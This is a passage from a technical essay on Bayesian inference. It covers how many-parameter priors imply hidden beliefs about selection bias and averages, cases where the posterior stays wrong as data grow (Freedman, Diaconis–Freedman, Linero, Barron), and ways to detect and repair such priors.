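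Independent priors reduce the bias because shrinkage errors in the two equations multiply. If each prior leaves 10% of the covariates' influence unadjusted, the error in the covariance is on the order of 1%, not 10%. The bias in the estimate of α is therefore of order P²/n² instead of P/n. With 10,000 observations, this allows up to several hundred covariates.

The new prior still implies a strong belief about selection bias. DiTraglia and Liu show that it does not fix the bias at zero, but their formula omits the subtraction of α from the simple comparison. With that step included, the bias in the running example is close to −α/2. The prior therefore nearly fixes the ratio of the bias to the effect at −1/2, and it implies almost no selection bias if the treatment has no effect. In their simulation the true ratio was −1/8, far from −1/2, and the method still did well.

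The simulation drew 200 datasets from the design above, with a true effect of 2. The next table gives the results when the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1. Coverage is the share of datasets in which a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Method | Coverage | Typical error | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian double machine learning, learned prior widths | 94% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
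| Bayesian double machine learning, fixed prior widths | 93% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Linero's added covariate | 93% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Frequentist double machine learning, full sample | 82% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Hahn and colleagues' method | 65% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Frequentist double machine learning, split sample | 56% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Independent priors, outcome equation only | 49% | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Independent priors gave the narrowest intervals, and about half of those intervals missed the true effect. The differences between the top three methods are small, and with 200 datasets the coverage figures have a standard error of about two percentage points. DiTraglia and Liu note that the design also suits Linero's method, because the β's are centred on a multiple of the γ's.

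The table leaves out ordinary least squares, which is equivalent to using flat priors on all the coefficients. In this design its typical error would be 0.10 and its intervals would have the correct coverage, so the best method reduces the error by only about a tenth. The harm came from shrinking the coefficients without regard to selection. But least squares has no unique solution when there are more covariates than observations, and some form of shrinkage is then unavoidable.

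With four times as much noise, independent priors had a typical error of 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best double machine learning method. At that noise level, the reduction in variance made up for the bias. The intervals from independent priors still contained the true value only 73% of the time, because they were about a third narrower than those from the other method.

Another option is to keep the prior and correct the posterior. Suppose the health agency's model predicts that 43% of people in every group have antibodies. It predicts about 17 too many positives among the 50 young people tested and about 17 too few among the 250 old people. Applying the Horvitz–Thompson weights, 10 for the young and 2 for the old, to these errors gives a correction of −133 people out of 1,000, which lowers the estimate from 43% to 30%. Melnychuk and colleagues apply this kind of correction to each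 posterior draw from a pretrained network. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) does something similar for tree ensembles with missing outcomes, using selection probabilities estimated beforehand from separate data.

These corrections depend on accurate estimates of the selection probabilities. In tests with TabPFN, Melnychuk and colleagues found that a measure of the remaining error fell as the training data grew, but rose above about 5,000 cases. They trace the rise to poor estimates for people whose chance of treatment is close to 0 or 1, because these people get the largest weights.

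### When the problem is mild

Strong correlation between the covariates weakens the effect, because it leaves the two models fewer separate directions to differ in. If each pair of 100 covariates has a correlation of 0.5, the induced prior on the selection bias is about as wide as with four uncorrelated covariates. Patients' records might have this structure if most entries reflect overall health. Both models would then depend heavily on overall health, and the prior would allow for a large bias in either direction. It would still nearly rule out a bias from the many smaller differences between patients with the same overall health.

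The problem also disappears if everyone has the same chance of selection, since the observed cases are then a random sample. Robins and Wasserman cite a 1969 result by Ericson that, when this chance is 1/2, a suitable prior that treats people as exchangeable gives an estimate as precise as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, up to a constant factor. If the outcome depends on the traits through a smooth function with few parameters, Ritov and colleagues expect the Bayesian estimate to be better than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

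Exchangeability alone does not help when selection varies. *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) responds to a version of the example by giving the individual rates a common distribution with unknown parameters, so that the data can inform the overall average. This removes the excessive confidence that many independent rates produce. But its version of the example has no missing outcomes, and in the two populations above, a common distribution would give an estimate of 5/8 for both.

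### Would a sensible prior have linked them?

Many Bayesians reply that the fault lies with this particular prior, not with Bayesian inference. An agency that sets different odds for different people usually has reasons, and those reasons often relate to the outcome. Likewise, doctors give treatments to patients they expect to benefit. An analyst who knows this should not treat the two models as unrelated. The economist Christopher Sims, whom DiTraglia and Liu quote, warned that in high dimensions, priors chosen for convenience "can unintentionally imply dogmatic beliefs about parameters of interest."

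Sims also proposed ways for a Bayesian to solve the Robins–Ritov problem. One is to assume that people with similar traits have similar rates. Robins and Wasserman respond that with very many traits, this would help only if the rates were assumed to be extremely smooth, and that assumption would introduce a large bias of its own. Another is to discard the original data and model only the weighted outcomes, which are 1/g(x) for a positive test and 0 otherwise. They agree that this works, as does a prior on b that depends on g in the right way. But they call such methods "frequentist pursuit", because their only purpose is to reproduce an answer that a frequentist gets directly.

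Ritov and colleagues construct a prior of this kind, in which each person's rate has a prior mean of 1/(1 + exp(−τ/g)), where g is the person's chance of being tested and τ is a single unknown number. The resulting estimate nearly matches the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. But the same prior can produce wrong estimates of other quantities, such as the share with antibodies among people who were likely to be tested. Ritov and colleagues conclude that priors like this are frequentist procedures in Bayesian form, since no one would hold them as beliefs before knowing which quantity to estimate.

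Independence also looks reasonable in some cases. Ritov and colleagues describe a university that surveys students about their academic interests and uses everything it knows about them to set their sampling probabilities. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate how many students are firstborn. Learning the sampling probabilities would give him no reason to revise his beliefs about birth order. Robins and Ritov argue more generally that once an analyst has asked the designer of the sampling scheme for all his opinions about the outcome, she should learn nothing more about it from the probabilities he chose.

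Robins and Wasserman add that independent priors are compatible with being certain that selection and outcome are correlated. An analyst might be sure that testing and antibodies both become more common with age, while thinking that learning the details of one pattern would not help her predict the details of the other. Independence therefore does not always mean assuming no selection bias, but the prior is still just as dogmatic. Suppose all the γ's and β's have prior mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. With 100 covariates, their inner product has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.17. With 10,000 covariates and prior means and standard deviations a tenth as large, the inner product still has mean 1, but its standard deviation is 0.017. The analyst now expects a large bias and is nearly certain of its size. For her to be unsure of it, the two models must share an unknown, such as κ.

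## Can the posterior stay wrong with unlimited data?

With a fixed number of parameters, such as the engineer's 1,000 failure rates, enough data will usually correct a badly placed prior. But if the unknown is a probability distribution that no finite list of numbers can describe, the posterior can become more and more certain of a wrong answer as data accumulate. This can happen even if the prior gave some probability to the region around every possible distribution.

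### Consistency and full support

Suppose the engineer records how long each part runs before it fails. She wants to learn the distribution of lifetimes, P, without assuming that it is normal or has any other standard shape. Her prior is therefore a probability distribution over possible distributions.

Her posterior is *consistent* at a true distribution P₀ if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of P₀ approaches 1 as the data grow without limit. A neighbourhood contains all the distributions within some distance of P₀, so the definition depends on how we measure distance. Two distributions of lifetimes are close in the *weak* sense if their cumulative curves, which give the share of parts that have failed by each date, nearly match. They are close in the *Hellinger* sense only if their densities nearly match.

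Two densities can be close in the weak sense but far apart in Hellinger distance. Take a density on the interval from 0 to 1 that switches rapidly between 0 and 2, spending half the interval at each value. It gives almost the same probability as the uniform density to any interval of ordinary length, so the two are close in the weak sense. But their squared Hellinger distance, ∫(√f − √g)², is 0.59 however fast the density switches.

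A prior has *full support* if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth. The statistician David Freedman showed in 1963 that full support is enough for consistency when there are finitely many outcomes, such as the faces of a die. It does not guarantee consistency when there are infinitely many outcomes.

### Doob's theorem and Freedman's counterexamples

Joseph Doob proved the most general positive result in 1949. Suppose the true parameter value is drawn from the analyst's own prior, and independent observations are then generated from the distribution it implies. If different parameter values imply different distributions, then under mild technical conditions the posterior is consistent with probability 1.

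*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The posterior probability of any fixed set is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value, and a bounded martingale converges. An unlimited sample also determines the true distribution, by the law of large numbers. The limit must therefore be 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it does not.

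The theorem allows exceptions, as long as the prior gives the set of exceptions probability zero. Miller mentions the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on one value, which satisfies the theorem even though the posterior is wrong for every other truth. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume, but when the unknown is a whole distribution, they can form a very large set. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (Bariletto, Flores and Walker, 2025) adds that the theorem does not identify the exceptions, so an analyst cannot use it to check whether a particular truth is one of them.

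Suppose a part has a 1/4 chance of failing at each use, so it lasts four uses on average. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) recalls a prior from Freedman's 1963 paper that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this truth, but whose posterior converges to a 3/4 chance of failure.

A simplified prior shows how this can happen. It uses distributions that each leave out one integer, a device from a later proof by Freedman that Kleijn (2017) describes in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*. Half of the prior probability goes to the wrong distribution, with a 3/4 chance of failure. The other half is divided among near-copies of the truth, where copy m is the true distribution with the value m removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Copies with large m are almost identical to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth contains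 some of them.

Each observation typically multiplies the likelihood of a copy, relative to the wrong distribution, by about 9. But the first part that lasts exactly m uses eliminates copy m. Copy 20 survives for about 950 observations on average, long enough to gain a factor of about 9⁹⁵⁰. Now let the prior probability of copy m be proportional to (1/9)^(2ᵐ). Copy 20 would then need about a million observations to catch up with the wrong distribution, and the data eliminate it long before that. The same happens to later copies, so the posterior converges to the wrong distribution.

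In 1965, Freedman answered the objection that nobody could build this prior without knowing the truth. He considered all pairs of a truth and a prior, and showed that the pairs for which the posterior is consistent form a *meagre* set, the topological counterpart of a negligible one. A meagre set can still contain every prior that anyone would want to use. Freedman had already described a family of priors, called tail-free, that are consistent at every distribution on the integers. Kleijn concludes that the 1965 result shows only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition.

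### Schwartz's condition

Lorraine Schwartz published such a condition in 1965. It requires the prior to give positive probability, for every δ > 0, to the distributions P with

D(P₀‖P) < δ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p₀/p) under the truth. If the prior satisfies this, the posterior is consistent at P₀ in the weak sense.

The condition works because D determines how fast the likelihood of P falls relative to that of the truth, typically by a factor of exp(−nD) after n observations. For distributions outside a given weak neighbourhood of the truth, there are tests whose error probabilities fall at least as fast as exp(−cn), for some c > 0. If the distributions with D below c/2 have positive prior probability ε, which does not depend on n, their combined weight stays above roughly ε × exp(−cn/2). For large n, this exceeds the total weight outside the neighbourhood,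 however small ε is.

The near-copies in the simplified Freedman example fail this condition. Copy m gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under the true distribution, so D is infinite even though the two distributions barely differ in the weak sense.

Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, explain that Hellinger consistency also requires some limit on the complexity of the model or on how the prior spreads its probability. In one of their examples, the data come from an interval of known width but unknown location. Any shift of the interval rules out some observations that can occur, which makes D infinite, so no prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition. The posterior can still be consistent, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

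### How much should a guess count?

The *Dirichlet process* is the standard prior for an unknown distribution. It has two settings, a guess H at the distribution and a concentration α. If the engineer divides the possible lifetimes into any finite number of ranges, the probabilities of those ranges have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α × H(range). The concentration acts as a number of imaginary observations, so after N real ones the posterior mean for any range is

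[α/(α + N)] × guess + [N/(α + N)] × observed share.

With α fixed at 10, the guess has a weight of 10% after 90 observations and 1% after 990, so the posterior is consistent in the weak sense. The prior also has full support in that sense if H gives positive probability to every range of lifetimes.

An analyst who is unsure how much weight to give her prior guess might put a prior on α. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, shows that this can leave the posterior wrong no matter how much data she collects. He came across this mistake as a reviewer of work by an analyst who wanted to "express ignorance" about that weight.

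The trouble starts with a property of the Dirichlet process that has nothing to do with the guess. Every distribution it generates is discrete, with all its probability on a list of separate values, so observations from it tend to repeat. After j observations, the next one is a fresh draw from H with probability α/(α + j), and otherwise it repeats an earlier value. If H is continuous, the probability that N observations are all different is

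L(α) = [α/α] × [α/(α + 1)] × … × [α/(α + N − 1)].

For ten observations, L(α) is about 1 in 3.6 million when α = 1, 3% when α = 10 and 65% when α = 100. Lifetimes measured precisely enough never repeat, so the data always favour a larger α, which means more trust in the guess. L(α) does not depend on the lifetimes themselves, so the evidence for a large α would be just as strong if every part had lasted a hundred times longer than the guess predicted.

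A simpler prior, which Linero attributes to Ferguson and colleagues (1992), has the same defect. It puts probability one half on the guess being exactly right and one half on a Dirichlet process centred on the guess. With α = 1, any ten different lifetimes favour the exact guess by 3.6 million to 1. Freedman and Diaconis had already found that mixing a Dirichlet or other tail-free prior with a single point can cause inconsistency for data on the integers (*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, 1983). Such mixtures resemble Jeffreys's method of giving an exact rule positive probability.

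When α has a continuous prior, the tail of that prior decides the outcome. Let t = α/N. The slope of log L(α) is the sum of j/(α(α + j)) over j from 1 to N − 1. As N grows, this sum approaches an integral, and the slope becomes

s(t) = 1/t − log(1 + 1/t).

The posterior density of α peaks where this slope equals the rate at which the log of the prior density falls. An exponential prior with rate c has a density proportional to exp(−cα), whose log falls at the constant rate c. The peak therefore satisfies

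1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c.

The weight on the guess is w = α/(α + N) = t/(1 + t), which gives 1/t = 1/w − 1 and 1 + 1/t = 1/w. Substituting these into the equation gives

1/w + log w = 1 + c.

For c = 1, the solution is w = 0.318, where 1/w is 3.146 and log w is −1.146. This solution doesn't depend on the number of observations, so the guess keeps about 32% of the weight however much data there is. Linero proves that the posterior for t concentrates at this solution.

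Suppose the engineer's guess implies that 50% of parts last more than five years, but the true share is 10%. Her posterior converges to 0.318 × 50% + 0.682 × 10%, or 22.7%. After a million observations, its standard deviation would be less than 0.05 percentage points.

With a half-normal prior of scale σ, the log density falls at the rate α/σ², which equals Nt/σ². At any fixed t this rate grows with N, so the solution moves towards t = 0, with t about σ/√N. With σ = 1, the weight on the guess is about 8% after 100 observations and 1% after 10,000. The posterior for α still goes to infinity, and after 10,000 observations α is about 100, a hundred times the scale of its prior. But α grows slowly enough that the overall posterior is consistent.

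With a half-Cauchy prior, the log density eventually falls at a rate of only 2/α. For large t, s(t) is approximately 1/(2t²), which equals 2/(Nt) when t = N/4. At the peak, the weight on the engineer's initial guess is then N/(N + 4), so collecting more data makes her more certain of that guess. The weight is 96% after 100 observations and 99.96% after 10,000.

| Prior on the concentration α | Weight on the guess in the limit |
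|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 0.1 | 7% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 32% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 66% |
| Exponential, mean 100 | 87% |
| Half-Cauchy | 100% |

An analyst who widens her exponential prior to seem less committed therefore permanently gives the guess more weight. A gamma prior with the same rate has the same limit. Schwartz's theorem does not apply, because a discrete distribution gives zero probability to almost every value that a continuous truth produces, which makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite.

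### A centre the posterior never finds

In the best-known example of inconsistency, a laboratory measures a quantity θ many times, and each measurement is Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ. The errors εᵢ are independent and symmetric around zero, but the shape of their distribution is an unknown nuisance parameter.

Diaconis and Freedman gave θ a standard normal prior. Independently of θ, they gave the error distribution a Dirichlet process prior centered on a Cauchy distribution, averaging each draw with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Dalal had proposed Dirichlet priors for this problem in 1979, so they did not invent the approach to make a point. In their example, the true θ is 0, and the errors have a smooth density on a bounded interval, with its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side. As the data accumulate, the estimate of θ moves close to γ or −γ, each with probability about one half,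 where γ is a nonzero number that depends on the error density.

The cause is again that no measurement repeats, so nearly every error counts as a new draw from the Cauchy guess in the posterior for θ, however many measurements there are. (The symmetry also allows mirror-image ties, when θ lies midway between two measurements, but these have little influence in this example.) The likelihood of θ is then approximately the product of 1/(1 + (Xᵢ − θ)²) over all the measurements.

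Diaconis and Freedman explain the result with a simpler error distribution, in which each error is +a or −a with equal probability and a is greater than 1. For a large sample, the best θ minimises

(1 + (a − θ)²)(1 + (a + θ)²) = θ⁴ − 2(a² − 1)θ² + (1 + a²)².

This is smallest at θ² = a² − 1. If a = 2, the likelihood peaks near 1.73 and −1.73, with a dip at the true value of 0. The ratio of the likelihood at the peaks to the likelihood at 0 grows by a factor of 1.25 per measurement on average, reaching about 5 billion after 100 measurements.

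Chance determines which of the two peaks the posterior favours. If 52 of 100 errors are positive, the posterior favours 1.73 over −1.73 by about 38,000 to 1. It switches to the other peak whenever the majority of errors changes sign. Spreading out the two error values eliminates ties among the measurements, but the problem remains.

The sample mean or median would converge to the true value here. The Bayesian estimate would too if the error density decreased on both sides of a single peak. Changing the guess from a Cauchy to another t-distribution does not help. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

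### Correct averages and wrong curves

In other examples, the posterior predicts the data correctly but is wrong about the curve that generated them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* (Coram, 2002) describes one that Diaconis and Freedman studied, with the independent uniform rates from earlier. Suppose the engineer wants to know how a part's probability of failure varies with temperature, where temperature is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Her prior draws a whole number k at random, divides the temperature range into 2ᵏ equal intervals and gives each an independent uniform failure rate.

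The posterior is consistent for every true curve except possibly one, a constant failure rate of one half. It is inconsistent for that curve if the prior on k has a heavy enough tail. When the pieces are so narrow that none contains more than one tested part, independent uniform rates give every outcome a probability of exactly one half. This matches the truth, so the data provide no evidence against even the finest divisions. The posterior then concentrates on curves that jump wildly between neighbouring temperatures. The predicted failure rate is right, but each of these curves is about 25 percentage points from the truth at a typical temperature.

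Vague priors can do worse in regression with a normally distributed outcome. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies an unknown function of infinitely many yes-or-no covariates. The prior mixes functions that depend on only the first k covariates, over different values of k. The estimates are consistent for every true function if the priors on these functions are standard normal, but "inconsistency is the rule" if they are flat.

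Andrew Barron's 1988 counterexample shows that even Schwartz's condition does not guarantee Hellinger consistency. The true density is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior probability goes to a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform, but the prior thins out very quickly near the uniform. The other half goes to jagged densities. For each whole number N, Barron cuts the interval into 2N² pieces and considers every density that equals 2 on half of the pieces and 0 on the rest. He gives each N a total prior weight proportional to 1/N² and splits it equally among that N's densities.

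A jagged density that equals 2 at all n data points has a likelihood 2ⁿ times that of the truth. When N is much larger than n, about 1 in 2ⁿ jagged densities does this, so the two factors cancel and the jagged half of the prior keeps a weight of order 1/n, the combined prior weight of these large values of N. The smooth half satisfies Schwartz's condition, but its weight falls to order exp(−2√n) infinitely often. With 100 observations, that is about 2 in a billion, compared with about 1 in 100 for the jagged half. The posterior therefore keeps returning to jagged densities, which give the right probability for any ordinary interval but have the wrong shape.

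In *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, Bariletto and Walker (2025) re-examine Barron's example to find out what must happen for Hellinger consistency to fail under Schwartz's condition. They first show that Barron's model is consistent at every density it contains except the uniform. They then prove a necessary condition for inconsistency in models where the likelihood ratio per observation stays bounded. The posterior must keep returning to densities whose likelihood is about exp(γn) times that of the true density, for some γ > 0, and the prior probability of those densities must be about exp(−γn). In Barron's example, γ is log 2.

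The two numbers have to match. If the prior probability were much larger than exp(−γn), the average likelihood ratio under the prior would grow exponentially, which is impossible because its expected value is always 1. If it were much smaller, the densities that Schwartz's condition guarantees near the truth would outweigh the misleading ones. Bariletto and Walker argue that a modeller could match them only by knowing the true density and building a contrived prior around it. They conclude that this kind of inconsistency "should not be a practical concern".

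The temperature example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Its prior satisfies Schwartz's condition, because k = 0 gives a single rate that may lie arbitrarily close to one half. On the finest divisions, typical curves in the posterior have a likelihood exp(0.19n) times that of the truth, and the prior probability of such curves is about exp(−0.19n). The exponents match because the average of the independent uniform rates equals the true rate. An analyst could build this prior without knowing the truth, and might well want to detect that temperature has no effect. Still, the failure occurs only if the true rate is exactly one half, and a prior on k with a lighter tail avoids it.

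The result of Bariletto and Walker also does not cover Linero's example or the location problem, since neither prior satisfies Schwartz's condition.

### Replies and repairs

One Bayesian reply is that the posterior fails only for truths the prior gave probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for an analyst who really believes the prior. If the engineer were certain that lifetimes repeat, she would be right to treat a lack of repeats as evidence. But they add that analysts usually have only rough information and pick one of many suitable priors for mathematical convenience. In Linero's example, the truths with probability zero include every continuous distribution, and someone measuring lifetimes could not reasonably ignore those.

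Diaconis and Freedman also give Bayesians a reason to care about consistency without referring to a true distribution. Under continuity conditions, a prior is consistent at every truth exactly when every analyst with a different prior is sure that the two sets of predictions will eventually merge. An analyst whose prior is inconsistent therefore cannot promise everyone else that enough data will bring agreement.

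Another reply is that the Dirichlet process is a poor prior. Barron argued this in the discussion printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, because the process gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than any model that treats them as independent draws from a fixed density. A *Dirichlet process mixture* addresses this by replacing each value with a smooth curve, such as a normal density centred on that value. Two parts can then share a component without having identical lifetimes, so the absence of ties no longer counts as evidence for the guess. Escobar and West (1995) developed simulation methods for such models. Linero reports that these mixtures avoid the inconsistency in his example, and that other researchers have established conditions under which they are consistent in both the weak and the stronger sense.

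Mixtures can still be wrong about other quantities, such as the number of components. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) considers a mixture of normal curves with α = 1, applied to data from a single normal distribution. The posterior probability that the data come from exactly one component does not converge to 1 as the sample grows. An engineer could therefore trust such a model's estimate of the lifetime distribution but not its estimate of the number of part types.

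Linero also warns that mixtures have more settings and can be hard to fit. For analysts who want to keep the plain Dirichlet process, he suggests choosing α by how well the model predicts observations left out of the fit, instead of giving α a prior. *Generalised variational inference* changes the updating rule. Bayes' theorem is equivalent to finding the distribution that best balances fit to the data against a penalty for departing from the prior, and that penalty can be unlimited. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) proposes a bounded penalty as a remedy for the location problem, though the result is no longer an ordinary posterior.

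### How inconsistency differs from concentration

Enough data can usually overcome a prior that concentrates on one value of a total or an average, because the prior's penalty on other values is large but fixed. Even the prior probability of exp(−1,758) for a factory with mostly reliable parts would eventually be outweighed by more tests of the same parts. In the inconsistent examples, the penalty grows as fast as the data. Under Linero's exponential prior, lowering the weight on the guess by any fixed amount below its limiting value incurs a penalty that grows in proportion to N.

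Both problems arise because the prior implies a strong belief that the analyst cannot see by checking one parameter or one range of values at a time. For independent failure rates, the belief is about their average, and for the Dirichlet process, it is about whether observations repeat.

In practice, a finite set of possible values can behave like a continuous range. Suppose the engineer records lifetimes to the nearest second over ten years. The number of possible values is finite, about 315 million, so her posterior is consistent if the prior has full support. But if 1,000 parts have lifetimes spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of even one tie is about 1 in 600. Her exponential prior with rate 1 would still leave about 32% of the weight on the guess, and she would need on the order of a hundred million parts before ties became common enough to correct it.

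## How can the implied beliefs be found and changed?

An analyst can find many of these beliefs before collecting data by simulating from her prior and looking at the quantities she cares about. If she would not defend what she finds, she can reweight the prior, make the parameters depend on a shared unknown, or start with a prior on the aggregate and divide it among the parameters.

### Simulating the aggregates

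The check has five steps:

1. List the aggregates that decisions depend on, such as the average failure rate of all parts or the share of variance that a model explains.
2. Write down a plausible range for each one, using past records or expert judgement, before seeing any simulated values.
3. Simulate the induced prior of each aggregate, as described earlier, using the same draws from the joint prior for all of them.
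4. Compare the simulated values with the plausible ranges.
5. Repeat the check whenever the model gains parameters, keeping the same ranges.

Suppose the engineer's company has records of earlier machines, whose parts failed at average rates between 2% and 15%. If she simulated 10,000 averages for a machine with 100 parts, using independent uniform priors, nearly all would lie between 39% and 61%. She would see that her prior gives almost no probability to the average rates the company has recorded.

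The conflict gets worse as she adds parts to the model. Her prior probability that the average is below 15% is 4.5% with two parts, 0.2% with five and about 0.002% with ten. She should compare each version of the model with the records, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss such gradual changes.

Plots of single parameters cannot reveal the problem. If every part's rate has a uniform prior, every plot is flat, whether the rates are independent or all exactly equal. Yet the average of 1,000 rates is almost certainly close to 50% in the first case and could be anywhere from 0% to 100% in the second. Plots of pairs are not much better, since a correlation of 0.1 is hard to see in a scatter plot but makes the prior for that average ten times wider than it would be under independence. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, attribute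 many independent priors to analysts' habit of reusing priors from earlier work on similar problems, one parameter at a time, without considering their joint effect.

Poor predictions are another warning sign. A regression with independent standard normal priors can predict worse as it gains predictors, and a prior that controls the explained variance can prevent this. Riha and colleagues found the same pattern when they added predictors in order of apparent usefulness and only 15 of the 50 affected the outcome. They advise analysts to re-examine the prior whenever a small model predicts better than a larger one that contains it.

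### What a simulation can miss

An analyst can learn little about rare events from ordinary simulation. If none of 10,000 draws falls in some region, the analyst can conclude only that the region's prior probability is probably below 0.03%. Estimating a probability p to within 10% takes about 100/p draws, which is 100 million draws for a one-in-a-million event.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the change. Suppose the engineer wants the prior probability that 1,000 parts have an average failure rate of 5% or less. She can simulate sets of 1,000 rates, drawing each rate from a density proportional to exp(−20θ), which has a mean of 5%, so about half of the sets will qualify. She then weights each qualifying set by its original prior density divided by the density she used. The average weight, counting the other sets as zero,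 estimates the probability, which is about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. Ten thousand sets are enough to estimate it to within about 6%, whereas ordinary simulation would never produce a qualifying set.

A more basic limitation is that the check covers only the aggregates on the list. If the engineer looked only at the overall average, she might accept a prior that is suitably vague about that average but assumes all 1,000 rates are equal. She can add the averages for each supplier, country and age of part, and the spread of the rates around them. But 1,000 parts have more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets, so she can't check them all and has to choose aggregates based on the decisions she expects to make.

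### Reweighting the prior

If an aggregate has an unacceptable induced prior, the most direct repair is to replace it. Let q(x) be the original prior on all the parameters x, f(x) the aggregate, q_f the density that q induces for it, and r the density the analyst wants. The new prior is

p(x) = q(x) × r(f(x)) / q_f(f(x)).

Dividing by q_f removes the induced belief, and multiplying by r puts the chosen one in its place.

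Many other priors would also give the aggregate the density r, but Handley and Millea (2019) proved in *Maximum-Entropy Priors with Derived Parameters in a Specified Distribution* that this one has the highest entropy relative to q. This relative entropy, ∫ p log(q/p), is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, so this prior is the closest to the original that satisfies the requirement.

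The proof is easier to follow if we split the divergence into two parts. The first compares the old and new densities of the aggregate, which the analyst has already fixed. The second compares the old and new distributions of the parameters given the value of the aggregate. Reweighting leaves these conditional distributions unchanged, so the second part is zero, the smallest value it can take. "Maximum entropy" therefore means the smallest change to q, so an analyst who starts from a different q gets a different answer.

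Handley and Millea illustrate the formula with two independent uniform variables, a and b, which we can treat as the failure rates of the engineer's two suppliers. Their sum s has the triangular density derived earlier, which is s below 1 and 2 − s above it. To make the sum uniform between 0 and 2, where its density is 1/2, she needs

p(a, b) = 1/(2s) if s ≤ 1, and 1/(2(2 − s)) if s > 1.

This raises the density near the corners where both rates are low or both are high. It also changes the prior for each rate, which becomes

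p(a) = −½ log(a(1 − a)).

This density is 0.69 at a = 0.5 and 2.31 at a = 0.01. The probability that a rate lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 rises from 20% to 34%, and the two rates now have a correlation of 0.5. She cannot avoid such side effects by also keeping each rate uniform, because the only prior that is uniform on each rate and on their sum makes the two rates equal.

Kessler, Hoff and Dunson (2012), in *Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation*, had already proposed the same reweighting for models whose unknown is a whole distribution. They also showed how to use it with the many existing programs that explore a posterior by proposing a change to the parameters and accepting it with some probability. The analyst estimates q_f from prior draws, then multiplies the program's acceptance ratio by r/q_f at the proposed parameters divided by r/q_f at the current ones.

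Kessler and colleagues tested this on the eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser. When they adjusted the settings of a standard prior to include information about the means and variances, they estimated the shape of the distribution poorly. With the reweighted prior, they included the same information and still estimated the shape well.

Kessler and colleagues allow multiplying the original prior by r without dividing by q_f if q_f is nearly flat compared with r. With many parameters it usually isn't. Suppose the engineer believes that the average rate of her 1,000 parts is about 5%, give or take 2 points, and multiplies her independent uniform priors by a normal density with that mean and standard deviation. Her new prior for the average centres on 42%, because the induced prior, which she did not divide out, is much narrower than the normal density.

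### Too few draws to reweight

Analysts often reweight posterior draws they already have, since this takes much less computation than running the analysis again. Reweighting works only if the original prior produced enough draws in the regions that the new prior makes more likely. With 100 parts, hardly any of the engineer's 10,000 simulated averages fall outside 39% to 61%, so no weights could make their distribution flat from 0% to 100%.

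In *The Goldilocks Prior*, Khadkikar and Sathyaprakash (2026) measured the harm from an implied belief in a study of colliding neutron stars. The gravitational waves depend on how easily each star stretches, mostly through one weighted combination of the two stars' stretchiness. Analysts commonly give this combination a flat prior from 0 to 5,000 and a second combination its own flat prior, then require each star's stretchiness to be non-negative. This requirement turns the first prior into a hump around 2,500, with very little probability near zero.

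Khadkikar and Sathyaprakash simulated signals with true values of 25, 50 and 100 for the first combination, at a strength where the prior still matters. The usual prior gave estimates that were too high for 25 and 50. Reweighting towards a flat prior did not fix this. For 25, it produced a sharp spike near zero that came from a single draw, and for 100, it worsened an estimate that was already accurate. At low signal strengths, some reweighted results happened to peak near the true value, so an analyst with only one dataset might not notice the failure. Khadkikar and Sathyaprakash therefore recommend building a better prior before the analysis, and theirs uses 105,000 physically plausible models of neutron-star matter.

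### Sharing an unknown

Reweighting made the engineer's two rates depend on each other. She can also build this dependence into her prior from the start. A correlation r between every pair of parameters keeps the variance of their mean above r times the variance of a single parameter.

Analysts rarely choose r directly. They usually use a hierarchical prior, in which the parameters share an unknown with its own prior. The engineer might give the typical failure rate m a uniform prior and draw each part's rate from a beta distribution with parameters km and k(1 − m), where a larger k makes the parts more alike. The correlation between any two rates is then (k + 1)/(k + 3), or 0.6 for k = 2. With 1,000 parts, the average rate is almost equal to m, so its prior is nearly flat. The mixture of Dirichlet priors for estimating entropy, described earlier, works the same way, with β as the shared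 unknown.

This also changes what she learns from data. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 parts failed 5% of the time in 20 tests, and independent uniform priors led her to estimate an average failure rate of 9.1%. If she gives m and k suitably wide priors, her estimate of the average is close to 5%, because all 20,000 tests now inform m. Her estimate for a part that failed once also falls from 9% to about 5%, and her estimate for an untested part falls from 50% to about 5%.

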